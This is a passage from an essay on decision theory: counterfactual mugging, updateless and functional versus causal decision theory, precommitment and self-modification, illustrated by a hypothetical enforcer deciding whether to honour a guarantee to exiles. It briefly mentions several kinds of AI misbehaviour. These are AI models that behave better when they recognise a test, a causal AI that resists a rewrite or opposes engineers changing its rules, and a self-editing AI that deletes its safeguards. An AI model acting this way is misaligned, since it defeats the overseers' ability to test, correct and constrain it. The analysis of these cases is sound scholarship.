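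A commenter on Nesov's post illustrates the point with a case in which Omega instead tells you that you would have had $10,000, but it simulated asking you for $100 and you refused. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays, and being that sort of person requires paying when Omega asks.

The choice can also be seen as cooperation between possible selves. The self who sees tails gives up $100 so that the self who sees heads can have $10,000, and in the two-bloc game a victorious enforcer gives up 10 for the sake of the exile it might have been. In a symmetrical variant that LessWrong credits to Chris Leong and a user called Cousin_it, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if it predicts that you would also have paid on the other side. An updateless agent ends up with $9,900 either way, while an agent that considers only the side it can see gets nothing.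 Ignoring what you would have done in an unrealised case can therefore make you poorer in the real one. This doesn't settle Nesov's original problem, because those who pay in the variant get real money for it, so a selfish person could consistently pay in the variant and refuse in the original.

Counterfactual mugging can arise without Omega. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a card game that they consider equivalent to Nesov's problem. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob can't see her face but understands very well how she thinks. They will play only once, and Alice has drawn a low card. If she shows it, Bob's probability falls to zero and she loses nothing. But if she is someone who shows low cards, Bob would infer that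 a hidden card is high, so she would have lost a dollar if she had drawn a high card. Her average loss would then be 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob always answers one half and she always loses 25 cents. To get this lower average, Alice must hide her low card and lose 25 cents that she could have kept by showing it.

### The case for refusing

The obvious objection is that the other case isn't real. You know that the coin landed tails, and the enforcer knows that it won. No version of the enforcer is in exile, keeping its property because of this restraint. Nesov asks whether giving up $100 for an "only counterfactual benefit" can count as winning, and according to LessWrong's entry, the slogan "rationalists should win" could equally support keeping the money.

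The two sides disagree about whether an agent should still give weight to a possibility after learning that it did not happen, though they accept the same facts about the coin and the same arithmetic. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) describes an updateless agent's prior as recording its creator's arbitrary "degrees of caring" about different possible worlds. On that reading, an enforcer that seizes the exiles' property because it cares only about the world it is in makes no mistake, but has different values from an enforcer that keeps its promise.

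The second objection is that nobody agreed to anything. Another commenter on Nesov's post tries to weaken it with a story about a lottery. While you are out, your neighbour Bob spends $100 to buy you one of the last two tickets for a $10,000 prize. The ticket loses, and he asks you to pay him back. One reader thought you would owe him the money, which suggests that a bargain you would have accepted can bind you. But other readers pointed out that you will still live near Bob and would like him to do you such favours again. It is also unclear whether Bob would have withheld the winnings from someone who wouldn't have repaid him. Without these differences, the story would be much closer to Nesov's, and you would have less reason to feel obliged. The two blocs have no treaty and no future dealings, so the losers can only argue that the enforcer would have signed a treaty.

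It is also hard to say which unrealised cases should count. One reader invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If you are certain to meet one of the two, and the chance of meeting No-mega is more than about 0.33, a policy of refusing does better. Defenders of paying answer that Omega is part of the problem as stated and nothing suggests that No-mega exists. A real enforcer would have less evidence about which cases to count. It might suspect that some third power would have sheltered it in defeat only if it had been known for ruthlessness, but it would have little chance of finding out once the contest was over.

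Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) adds a version in which Omega comes back a week later and asks for money again, citing the same toss. The prior still gives heads and tails equal weight, so the calculation gives the same result as before. The guarantee is more like this than a single payment, since the enforcer has to leave the exiles' property alone year after year. If the enforcer gives up 10 every year and the rival's mercy would have saved it 100 every year, an updateless enforcer has as much reason to continue in the fiftieth year as in the first. If the 100 is instead the total saving, then at even odds the policy stops being worthwhile after ten years, when the enforcer has given up 100, and an enforcer choosing its policy beforehand would have to take that into account.

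### Whether paying the driver commits you to paying Omega

Someone can think the hitchhiker should pay the driver and still refuse to pay Omega, depending on their reasons. In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski distinguishes "all-upside" problems, where reasoning from an earlier standpoint benefits you in the situation you are in, from "mixed-upside" problems, where the gain goes to possible selves you no longer believe in. LessWrong classes Parfit's hitchhiker as all-upside and counterfactual mugging as mixed-upside. Demski thinks it is quite possible to build a decision theory that gets all-upside problems right but not mixed-upside ones, and unlikely that any natural theory would do the reverse.

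A reply to Demski's post holds that the gains go to other possible selves in both kinds of problem, and that the difference is what refusing would imply about your situation. If the driver predicts perfectly, a traveller who would refuse never reaches the city. But someone who refuses Omega is still there and keeps the $100. The exile cases differ in the same way. Exiles who trusted the guarantee would not have left if the enforcer had been going to rob them, whereas a bloc's defeat does not depend on what the enforcer does next.

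Yudkowsky's timeless agent pays the driver because it reasons that otherwise it would have died in the desert. That gives it no reason to pay Omega, and in 2009 Yudkowsky listed the mugging among the problems his theory could not solve. An enforcer built on such reasoning could keep its word to exiles who left voluntarily and rob the ones it had defeated. People who would pay the driver out of gratitude owe Omega nothing, because Omega has done nothing for them. But an agent that pays the driver because paying is the best policy by its prior must also pay Omega, since the same method gives paying Omega an expected value of 4,950.

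Philosophers who write about promises and threats make a similar distinction. According to MacIntosh (2013), David Gauthier's 1984 theory made it rational both to honour an assurance and to carry out a threat that had failed to deter. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) presents a later theory that endorses only honouring assurances. Someone who honours an assurance that worked has already benefited from it, whereas a failed threat has brought its maker nothing, so carrying it out is a pure loss. Paying the driver resembles honouring an assurance, while paying Omega is like carrying out a failed threat in that the payer loses money and has gained nothing, although nobody has threatened anyone.

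If a chance of a benefit counts as a benefit, paying might be rational, since each bloc had an even chance of needing protection until the contest ended. But the same reasoning would make it rational to carry out threats that failed, since they also had some chance of working. MacIntosh objects more fundamentally that neither of Gauthier's theories does what Gauthier intended. On the received view, an act is rational only if it advances the agent's aim. MacIntosh argues that both theories count exactly the same acts as rational as that view does, and so support neither assurances nor threats.

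### A mathematical fact in place of the coin

So far we have assumed that chance decides who wins the contest. A real contest between two blocs might depend on a fact that could not have been otherwise, such as which of two algorithms is faster. The winner might then be able to prove afterwards that it was bound to win.

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The digit is 8, an even number, so Omega asks for $100. If it had been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to anyone who would have paid on an even digit. Someone who hasn't worked out the digit can reasonably treat odd and even as equally likely, and then paying again has an expected value of $4,950. Unlike the coin toss, though, the digit could not have turned out differently.

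This makes it unclear what Omega is predicting. If the digit is odd, Omega has to determine what you would do if it were even. Nesov's answer is that Omega takes your program, finds the step where it works out whether the digit is odd or even, substitutes the opposite result and checks whether the rest of the program pays. In the discussion under the post, Dai objected that there is no objective fact about what a program would do if a false mathematical statement were true. The result depends on how Omega makes the substitution. Dai also asked whether Nesov would still pay if the condition were that 0 is even. Omega could instead ask what you would do if someone told you that the digit was even, and running your program on that input would give a definite answer. But if you could check the digit yourself, you would discover that the statement was false.

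*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives an argument for paying anyway. Suppose an AI that can't yet calculate the digit has to write a successor that will be able to. The successor will face Omega, and the AI will keep any winnings and bear any losses. The AI must decide only whether the successor should pay if Omega asks. Having it pay is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that assigns probabilities to unknown digits will take that bet. The successor must then pay even when the answer is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4 and paying benefits only a mathematically impossible world. The post describes this conclusion as startling but offers no clear way to avoid it.

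*A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (Dai 2012) applies the same idea to a contest for control, and its example is closer to the case of the two blocs than any other in this literature. One AI wants only paperclips and another only staples. Because the millionth digit of pi is odd, Omega has given the first AI control of a universe that could produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. Had the digit been even, the staple-maker would have controlled a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The staple-maker asks for control, arguing that both AIs would have agreed to swap before either knew the digit, since each would then have had an even chance of getting 10²⁰ of what it wants instead of 10¹⁰.

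One commenter at first thought the winner should refuse, because a winner that knows it has won can no longer receive the larger prize, and the loser has nothing to bargain with. But the same commenter then noticed that, on that view, learning the digit would leave both AIs with worse prospects whatever the digit turned out to be. After changing sides more than once, the commenter admitted to not knowing the right decision, and Dai reported being similarly unsure.

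Dai also asks how far back this reasoning should go. If the winner should act as though it did not know the millionth digit of pi, perhaps it should also forget the first digit, or that 1 + 1 = 2. Demski sees no natural stopping point in mathematics, whereas with a coin it is clear which piece of knowledge to set aside. The agent has to know little enough to find the bet attractive but still understand the problem it is in. For example, if the question is whether some huge number is prime, the agent must decide how many quick primality tests to run before choosing a policy. A commenter on Demski's post adds that an agent too weak to prove the answer is also too weak to prove that the answer is hard to find, so it can't safely treat the question as a coin toss.

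For the enforcer, this puts the threshold of 0.909 itself in dispute. Before anyone had compared the blocs' algorithms, each side might have put its chances at one half. Enough calculation would show that the winner's chance was 1 all along. The losers will want the enforcer to reason from the earlier state of ignorance, and the enforcer will be tempted to reason from the later knowledge. Another comment in the same discussion gives the enforcer a legitimate reason for caution. If Omega looks for complicated statements it already knows to be false and offers you prizes that depend on their being true, you should refuse even if you can't tell they are false. A defeated bloc could similarly search for a question on which the contest would once have looked evenly balanced.

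## The case that an earlier commitment does the work

The two blocs could have avoided the dispute about coins and digits by binding themselves before the contest. At even odds, a treaty protecting the loser's property would have been worth 45 to each bloc, provided that something could force the winner to keep it. The winner would then have had no decision left to make, so it would not have needed an unusual theory of rational choice.

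The most familiar explanation of how promisors resist temptation is that they precommit while they still have a reason to. A precommitment is an act at a particular time that removes or penalises a later option. Ulysses removed the option of going to the Sirens by having himself tied to the mast, and a deposit that a cheater would forfeit penalises the option to cheat.

A deposit would work in the exile game. Suppose that before the exiles decide, the enforcer lodges a bond worth 30 with a foreign bank, which will pay it to the exiles if the enforcer seizes their property. Seizing would then bring the enforcer 110 − 30 = 80, while keeping the guarantee would still bring 100. Even a CDT enforcer would therefore keep it, and the exiles can foresee this and leave. The enforcer should be willing to spend up to 100 on this arrangement, since without it the exiles resist and it gets nothing. But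 the bank has to be able to pay out against the enforcer's wishes. If the enforcer thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that the bank can do so, it expects to lose 7.5 of the bond by seizing and gain 10, so a CDT enforcer would seize.

The enforcer also has a reason to prefer a weak commitment. Suppose it can choose the probability r that its commitment holds, and it will expropriate the exiles if the commitment fails. The exiles leave as long as r is above 0.3. With r at 0.31, the enforcer's expected payoff is 0.31 × 100 + 0.69 × 110 = 106.9, which is more than the 100 it would get from a perfect commitment.

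### Binding the AI that would do the seizing

A dominant power may have no bank or court outside its control, but it still has to act through agents, and it could build those agents to refuse certain orders. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, proposes this for states. A state's AI agents would follow its instructions unless that would breach a designated treaty. The article extends an earlier proposal by O'Keefe and others for "law-following AI", which would refuse to break the law on anyone's behalf.

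In one version, before the agent accepts a goal or takes an action, it looks for treaty provisions that the plan might breach and reasons through the plausible readings of each. If the text is unclear, it can consult the rulings of an arbitral body. It then estimates the risk of a breach and refuses if the risk is higher than the treaty allows. If the guarantee were such a treaty, the agent would refuse an order to seize the exiles' property, however much the ruler stood to gain.

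One of the article's reasons for wanting such agents is a problem similar to the exiles'. A state that leads in AI might promise a share of the benefits to states that have fallen behind. Those states may fear that it will break the promise once the gap in power has grown too wide for them to do anything about it. According to the article, treaty-following agents might make such promises "nearly irrevocable".

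AI agents that are loyal to a ruler and indifferent to law would leave the exiles worse off than human officials do. An official may find an order to rob people repugnant, leak it to the press or worry about prosecution under the next government. The article argues that a loyal but lawless AI would have little reason to do any of this, and it cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than people did. Such an agent could also look for loopholes, such as leaving the exiles' title deeds alone but closing the only port through which they can sell anything. Replacing officials with such agents therefore removes a check on the ruler's conduct, and designing the AI to follow treaties would restore one.

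The article describes several technical obstacles. In an international law competition in 2025, anonymous AI-written submissions earned average to superior scores, but the judges found their substantive analysis weaker than their organisation. In experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, AI models correctly described how to establish a rule of customary international law but then did not use that method. Some models also behave better when they recognise a test, so good conduct before the exiles leave would be imperfect evidence of good conduct afterwards. Even an AI that follows the treaty perfectly protects the exiles only while it stays in charge, so the ruler is not bound if it can replace that AI with another system.

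### An enforcer that rewrites itself

An AI might need no outside help, because it could bind itself by changing its own code, and CDT sometimes recommends this. Soares and Fallenstein describe a CDT agent that is about to be copied and will then face its copy in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Before the copying, the agent can rewrite itself to cooperate. CDT recommends this because both resulting agents will inherit the change. If the agent misses that chance and gets another just after the copying, CDT advises against the same change, even though the agent's preferences are the same, because it now regards its copy's behaviour as beyond its influence.

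A CDT agent that expected Newcomb-like problems would write a successor, usually called "Son of CDT" (the title of its entry in Arbital, an online reference work). Soares and Fallenstein conclude that if the agent rewrites itself at time t, the successor will do well in Newcomb-like problems that begin after t and badly in those that began before it.

Suppose two groups of potential exiles are deciding whether to leave or resist. The early group copies the enforcer's code in year 0, uses it to forecast what the enforcer will do, and cannot check the code again. In year 1 the enforcer rewrites itself. The late group reads the new code in year 2, and then each group leaves or resists according to its forecast. In year 5 the enforcer can seize the property of anyone who left, and gains 10 if it does. For simplicity, both groups forecast perfectly.

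In year 1, a CDT enforcer writes new code that will cause the late group's forecast. A rule to spare that group is worth 100 and a rule to rob it is worth 0, so the enforcer writes the rule to spare it. The early group's forecast already exists, so the new code can't change it. Robbing that group therefore looks better however likely it is to leave, and the enforcer writes a rule to rob it. But the early group has the code that would write this rule, so it foresees the result and resists. The enforcer gets 100 from the late group and nothing from the early one.

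An enforcer that has used FDT or UDT since year 0 gets 100 from each group. It treats the early group's forecast as depending on its procedure, even though the forecast is five years old when the enforcer acts. Updateless CDT would not achieve this, for the same reason it fails when the exiles can examine only a copy of the enforcer. If engineers had replaced a CDT enforcer with an updateless one in year 1 and the early group had not foreseen it, that group would have modelled a different procedure, so the new enforcer would not have this reason to spare it.

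A CDT agent may even resist a rewrite that would have helped it. In Soares and Fallenstein's retro blackmail problem, a researcher has an AI's original source code and can release a virus that will cost the AI $150 million unless it pays $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the AI will pay. The AI has a chance to rewrite itself so that it will never pay. A CDT agent declines, because it thinks the rewrite can't change how the researcher's model of its old code behaves. If the threat is coming anyway, the rewrite would only make the agent lose $150 million instead of $100 million. A CDT agent sure of being blackmailed would pay as much as $49 million to avoid the rewrite. The CDT enforcer would likewise oppose any engineer who tried to extend its new rule to the early group.

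An agent cannot rewrite itself early enough to affect a prediction made before it existed. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes her prediction before the agent is born. A CDT agent with unlimited power to bind itself still takes both boxes and gets only $1,000. Exiles who studied the enforcer's blueprints before anyone switched it on would be in the predictor's position.

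An EDT enforcer that rewrote itself could do better. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, a post about why anyone would become updateless, points out that the decision to rewrite is evidence about earlier predictions, so an EDT agent's successor may honour a forecast that a CDT agent's successor would ignore. But the successor has no new reason to make sacrifices because of facts the agent already knew when it rewrote itself. If the early group had left before year 1, the EDT enforcer would know they were gone, and it would lose 10 for nothing by adopting a rule of sparing them. Similarly, a bloc that rewrote itself after winning the contest would have no reason to show mercy to the loser.

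### Acting as though bound

Because binding is useful and binding late leaves gaps, a decision theory could require agents to do whatever they would have bound themselves to do. Meacham constructs such a theory in reply to a defence of the standard theories by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one after another within two minutes. The value of each piece to her equals its size. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, a loss of 10. Taking any single piece doesn't change whether she takes finitely or infinitely many, so under both CDT and EDT she should take each piece she is offered. She ends up with the whole apple but loses Eden, for a total of 1 − 10 = −9.

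If Eve could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would have nearly all the apple and stay in Eden. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that nothing is wrong with the theories, and that rational agents who can't bind themselves are exploited in some situations. By the same defence, the CDT enforcer that ends up with nothing in the exile game reasoned correctly but had no way to bind itself.

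Meacham rejects the excuse because a game with a rope in it is a different game. Omniscience would help an agent too, but that doesn't entitle a theory to give bad advice to everyone who isn't omniscient. The excuse would work if no theory could avoid the bad result without binding, but Meacham's "cohesive" decision theory can. A comprehensive strategy, CS, states what to do in every possible decision problem. The agent finds the strategy with the highest value of

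CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) · iu(w)

and performs the act that this strategy picks out for its present situation. The sum runs over possible worlds w, iu(w) is the initial value the agent gives each world, and ic(w : CS) is the world's initial probability on the supposition that the agent follows the strategy. In the exile game, with exiles who foresee its conduct, the best strategy is to keep the guarantee.

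Meacham's theory is very close to the updateless theory that Dai had published the year before, but it uses ordinary causal or evidential probabilities and has no counterpart to FDT's shared procedures. Meacham stresses that it requires no willpower, plans, foresight or earlier commitment, unlike the older related theories of McClennen (resolute choice) and Gauthier. The agent need never have held the initial probabilities. Meacham prefers to read them as the probabilities the agent ought to have if it had no evidence.

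Some readers asked why anyone should do what seems reasonable by their initial probabilities instead of their current ones. Meacham replies that if "reasonable" here means maximising expected value by current probabilities, the question assumes that the standard theory is right. That removes one objection but gives no positive reason to accept cohesive theories. Meacham's reason is that they give more intuitive verdicts in cases like Eve's. They also give some odd ones. An alcoholic who enjoys the company at a bar knows that she will probably drink if she goes. Under a cohesive theory, she should go anyway, because the best strategy is to go and not drink. By the same logic, an enforcer that expected its ruler to corrupt its code in year 4 might still offer the guarantee in year 0, even though an agent that can't count on its own later conduct needs an external constraint.

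Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar case for FDT, arguing that if it is rational to precommit to something, it is also rational to behave predictably as though you had. Precommitting takes foresight, planning and often money. An FDT agent gets the same benefit without these by acting as it would ideally have bound itself to act. An FDT enforcer therefore does not need the foreign bank if the exiles can read its code.

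They add that the correct theory of choice should endorse its own use. The philosopher Brian Skyrms raised this question in 1982. Under Meacham's test, a theory recommends itself if the conduct of someone who follows it is among the best by the theory's own standards. Meacham excludes people who expect to forget things, change their values or lapse, because applying the test to them would be unfair. CDT and EDT still fail. By CDT's standards, it is best to abandon CDT for future problems and keep it for those already under way. Yudkowsky and Soares report that some causal decision theorists, including Burgess and Joyce, accept this and hold that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time.

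Self-endorsement matters in practice for an AI that can edit its own code. Demski observes in *Understanding Trust* that safeguards aren't enough if the system has a motive to remove them. The paper therefore looks for properties that persist through self-modification, which it calls tiling, and gives basic results for several versions of updateless decision theory. An enforcer that can edit its own code protects the exiles only if it doesn't want to delete whatever makes it keep the guarantee.

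Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, accepts that someone who learns of Newcomb's problem before the prediction should bind themselves to take one box if they can, but denies that this makes taking one box a rational choice. Someone who binds themselves turns their future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything. So even if binding yourself is rational, it doesn't follow that you should act as though you were bound when you aren't. The FDT enforcer is not bound in year 5 and chooses freely, and the fact that it would have been wise to bind itself in year 0 doesn't show that its choice in year 5 is wise.

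### One general commitment

Someone persuaded by Schwarz can still get most of what FDT offers. An agent can't list every problem in advance, but it could make a single commitment to act, in any problem, as it would have wanted to commit to acting had it known about that problem. *Disentangling four motivations* calls this a meta-commitment. On this reading, FDT describes what such a commitment covers. Its supporters need only say that making the commitment was rational, not that sparing the exiles in year 5 is. The enforcer spares them because it is still following the commitment, perhaps to its regret.

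This claim is more modest than the one Yudkowsky and Soares defend, and it leads to nearly the same conduct. The remaining difference is that a commitment is made at a particular time. For a human, the timing hardly matters, because nobody had an accurate enough model of the person beforehand to exploit it. Software is easier to copy and store, so anyone who kept the enforcer's year-0 code could put the enforcer in a problem that began before it had committed to anything.

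Another difficulty, which Schwarz raises, is that an agent making such a commitment doesn't know what situations it will face. In a case called Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts $1 million in the closed box only for people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge case, so those committed to taking one box in the original get $1,000 and the others get $1,001,000. The enforcer might similarly meet a foreign power that gives 100 to any ruler it judges ruthless enough to rob exiles. If meeting such a power were exactly as likely as meeting exiles who could read its code, a commitment to keep the guarantee would be worth no more than a commitment to break it.

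Schwarz thinks nobody can say which disposition would do better without more information about the world. A commenter replied that people often reward those they judge trustworthy, while demons of this sort are rare. That seems right about ordinary life, and an enforcer would usually know something about the powers around it. But the case for the commitment then depends on evidence about the world, so not every rational agent should make the commitment automatically.

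### Whether the policy has to come first

An enforcer that bound itself keeps its word because its policy was fixed before it stood to gain from seizing the exiles' property. This required an earlier act, and either the enforcer or its designers had to foresee a temptation of roughly this kind. An updateless enforcer needs neither the act nor the foresight, so the two explanations are distinct.

Suppose that in year 5 surveyors find a previously unknown mineral under the exiles' land. The guarantee doesn't mention it, and the enforcer has never considered what to do about one. It now uses its prior to compare policies for this situation. It concludes that if its procedure led it to rob people over finds of this size, the exiles would probably have foreseen that and resisted. So it leaves the mineral alone, following a policy it worked out only after the temptation arose. UDT1.1 chooses its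 policy "before" it looks at its input, but this is only the order of steps in a calculation, and the enforcer could carry out all of them in one afternoon in year 5. Nobody need ever have held the prior used to evaluate the policies, as Meacham's probabilities for an agent with no evidence show.

History still matters, because the exiles must have modelled a procedure that the enforcer still runs. Somebody also had to build the enforcer to be updateless, and for the ruler that was a precommitment made at a particular time. But the builders didn't have to foresee the mineral, or even the guarantee. The enforcer's own reason for sparing the exiles is its comparison of policies.

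The two kinds of enforcer differ in several cases. In the table, the enforcer on the left used CDT to choose its binding in year 1, and the one on the right has been updateless since year 0.

| Case | Enforcer that bound itself in year 1 | Updateless enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Someone foresaw the temptation | Keeps the guarantee | Keeps the guarantee |
| The exiles made their forecast before the binding | Seizes | Keeps the guarantee |
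| Nobody foresaw the situation | Keeps the guarantee if the binding is broad enough | Works out the best policy by its prior, and follows it |
| The guarantee no longer benefits anyone | Keeps it anyway | Seizes if the exiles would not have minded |
| The exiles cannot read the enforcer | Keeps the guarantee if the binding covers them | Seizes |

The guarantee might stop benefiting anyone if the last exile died without heirs and left some empty warehouses. A strict binding would still forbid the enforcer to take them. An updateless enforcer would consider whether the exiles would have refused to leave had they known it would take abandoned buildings. If they wouldn't have minded, a policy with that exception gets the enforcer both the same peaceful departure and the warehouses. The exiles might still prefer the strict binding, because the updateless enforcer would decide what they would have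 minded.

If the exiles can't tell at all how the enforcer makes decisions, its policy has no effect on whether they leave, so the updateless reason for sparing them disappears. A binding commitment doesn't depend on anyone understanding how the enforcer thinks. Exiles who couldn't understand its code might still be able to check that a bank held the enforcer's bond. If they could check neither the code nor the bond, a CDT enforcer would have had no reason to bind itself for their sake, but a binding commitment it had made for another reason, such as a treaty with a neighbouring state, would still protect them.

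## The case that a rational enforcer breaks the promise

An enforcer that never bound itself can still choose whether to seize the exiles' property once they have left. Most academic decision theorists accept some form of CDT or EDT, and under either theory a rational enforcer seizes it. They can agree that a policy of keeping the guarantee was worth more at the outset, but they deny that this gives the enforcer any reason to give up 10 now. Philosophers have argued the point using cases about blackmail and boxes, but most of what they say carries over to the exile game.

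### When irrationality pays

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) grew out of a report he wrote for a philosophy journal on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He starts from the point, long accepted by causal decision theorists, that people can be better off for being irrational. Suppose a blackmailer knows a man's secret, and publishing it would hurt them both. Paying would hurt him less than publication, and she can foresee that he will pay, so she blackmails him. If she knew he was irrationally stubborn, she would leave him alone. Stubbornness would benefit him, but it doesn't follow that refusing is rational once she has made her demand. In the same way, an enforcer that irrationally kept its promises would get 100, while a rational one would get nothing.

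In Schwarz's next case, the payment is only a dollar. A blackmailer who predicts people extremely well, though not infallibly, will ruin you unless you pay, and you will never be in such a situation again. If she is reliable enough, FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse rarely receive such threats. Schwarz calls this "insane", because you have already received the threat and can no longer avoid it. Similarly, the enforcer can't choose whether the exiles leave, only between 110 and 100. Schwarz admits that this won't persuade anyone with the opposite intuition, and that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

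A commenter on the post suggested a case closer to a promise, and Schwarz tidied it up. On Monday Alice gives Fred $20. On Friday she asks for $9 back, and convinces him that she would have given him only $10 if she had not worked out that FDT would have him return the $9. Fred never promised anything, and Alice can't make him pay. He keeps $20 if he refuses and $11 if he agrees. But under FDT he compares the $11 with the $10 he would have received if his decision procedure's answer had been "refuse", so he hands over the $9. The commenter wondered whether Fred is supposed to imagine a different sum in his pocket from the one he has. An FDT enforcer does something similar when it compares 100 with 0 even though it can see that the exiles' houses are empty.

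Whether enforcers that keep their promises do better depends on which enforcers you compare. When exiles forecast well, enforcers that use FDT average far more than those that use CDT. But among enforcers whose exiles have left, each one that uses CDT has 10 more than any that uses FDT.

Schwarz thinks it is fairer to compare agents who face the same decision, however they came to face it, and by that test selfish CDT agents generally do better. He accepts that selfish FDT agents often have the better average across a population. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, defends a standard much closer to the average. He begins with results, whereas philosophers usually begin with principles that seem obvious, such as doing what is best at the time of the decision, and only afterwards look at how well people who follow them do. In his view, a way of deciding is rational if it reliably produces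 what the agent values, given what the agent believes. He therefore recommends following the plan that was best at the beginning. He objects that, on the standard view, we should expect rational people to do worse quite often than if they were irrational. A causal decision theorist can accept that consequence and blame the loss of the 100 on the exiles' forecast rather than on any mistake by the enforcer.

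### Fair and unfair tests

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in fair problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the dilemma at hand. Schwarz doubts that this standard is neutral, because a causal decision theorist will say that the outcome of Newcomb's problem also depends on what is already in the box, which the agent can't affect. The enforcer's payoff likewise depends on whether the exiles left. MacAskill (2019) similarly argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that CDT, EDT and FDT each define expected utility differently, and that each does best by its own definition.

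Fairness is also hard to define. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a game in which someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses and other agents might not, even though the punishment depends only on how each agent acts. The game seems unfair, but Yudkowsky and Soares can't yet say in general how to correct for this kind of unfairness.

Schwarz describes a case in which he thinks FDT agents do worse than CDT agents, though it is too disputed to be strong evidence. You are deciding whether to have children, which you know would make you miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, you would quite possibly not exist, and you would rather exist in misery than not at all. So if you follow FDT, you have children and are miserable, while someone who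 follows CDT stays childless and happy. One commenter objected that the two people face different stakes, because only the FDT follower's existence is tied to the choice. Another argued that your father can't have faced the same problem unless his existence also depended on his choice. Schwarz replied that you need only have reason to believe he faced the same problem.

Demski, replying to MacAskill, offers the clearer standard of a policy's expected value under the agent's own prior. In a simple game this value is well defined, and keeping the guarantee scores higher than breaking it. But a critic who thinks the enforcer should use everything it now knows has no reason to accept a standard that sets some of that knowledge aside.

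### Bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection is a case he calls Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one holds a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. The right one is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now dead, simulated you to predict which box you would take. She put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that you would take the right one, and she left a note saying that she had predicted this. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your choices again. You should pay the $100 according to CDT and EDT, but take the box with the bomb according to FDT.

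FDT gives this answer because an agent whose policy is to take the left box, even on seeing a bomb there, almost always finds the box empty and saves $100. The agent dies once in 10²⁴ cases, so the policy is better unless the agent values its life at more than $10²⁶.

MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. The principle is that if you know for certain what each option will bring, you should take the one that brings the most. Taking the bomb violates it, and so does keeping the guarantee in the ordinary exile game, though the enforcer loses much less than the person who takes the bomb.

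A commenter pointed out that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated person saw. If the simulation saw an empty left box, it would have taken that box, so a bomb can only be there by mistake. What you do on seeing a bomb doesn't affect that prediction, so an updateless agent pays the $100. The disputed advice follows only if the simulation saw a bomb too.

The exile game can be altered to match. Suppose the exiles own a dam above the enforcer's capital. They maintain it only if they foresee that the enforcer would respect the guarantee even when the dam was about to burst. Otherwise they neglect it, since they don't expect to keep it. The enforcer gets 100 if the dam is sound, 90 if it has to seize and drain a failing one, and −1,000,000 if the dam bursts. The exiles' forecasts are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. The enforcer now finds the dam about to burst. Only the enforcer can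 drain it in time, and nobody else will ever learn what it did.

An updateless enforcer leaves the dam alone and is ruined. Under its prior, a policy of respecting the guarantee even here is worth almost exactly 100, and a policy of seizing is worth 90. A critic would find this absurd, because the enforcer can see the water coming and could stop it.

The absurd result depends on nearly perfect forecasts. The updateless enforcer leaves a failing dam alone only if the exiles' forecasts fail less than about once in 100,000 cases. If they failed once in 100, a policy of leaving the dam alone would be worth −9,901, and the enforcer would seize. Bomb therefore gives little reason to expect an updateless enforcer to act recklessly when dealing with real exiles. But Bomb was meant to test whether the theory is true. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's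 Bulldog (2026) argues that the rarity of the case is irrelevant, because the advice is crazy whenever it applies.

Demski disagrees about rarity because, by the problem's own description, people who would take the left box have overwhelming odds of doing better. He compares the critics to a gambler who takes a bet at a trillion trillion to one in their favor, loses, and then complains that it was a bad bet. But the comparison leaves out the critics' main objection, which is that the enforcer can still drain the dam, whereas the gambler can't get the stake back once the dice have landed.

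Some defenders suggest that you might be the simulation, in which case taking the left box saves the real you $100. Bentham's Bulldog replies that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so you know you aren't it. Besides, a selfish simulation would have no reason to care about the real person's money.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, recasts the bomb case as ransomware to make it less strange. An extortionist encrypts a company's data only if it predicts that the company will pay, because the extortionist would lose something too if the company refused. A company that never pays is almost never attacked. Very rarely, the prediction fails and the company loses its data. Many people would still call never paying a sensible policy. The post summarizes the disagreement as "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy",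 and expresses doubt that the word "rational" can settle which side is right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) describes the person who takes the bomb as honouring a general commitment, without calling the act rational.

Bentham's Bulldog adds a case that resembles the guarantee more closely than Bomb does, because the agent has already benefited. Everyone falls into a deep sleep. A predictor wakes you only if it predicts that, thirty years later, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. Its predictions are 99.9 per cent accurate, and waking is very good for you. You wake up, and thirty years later, under FDT, you should cut off your leg.

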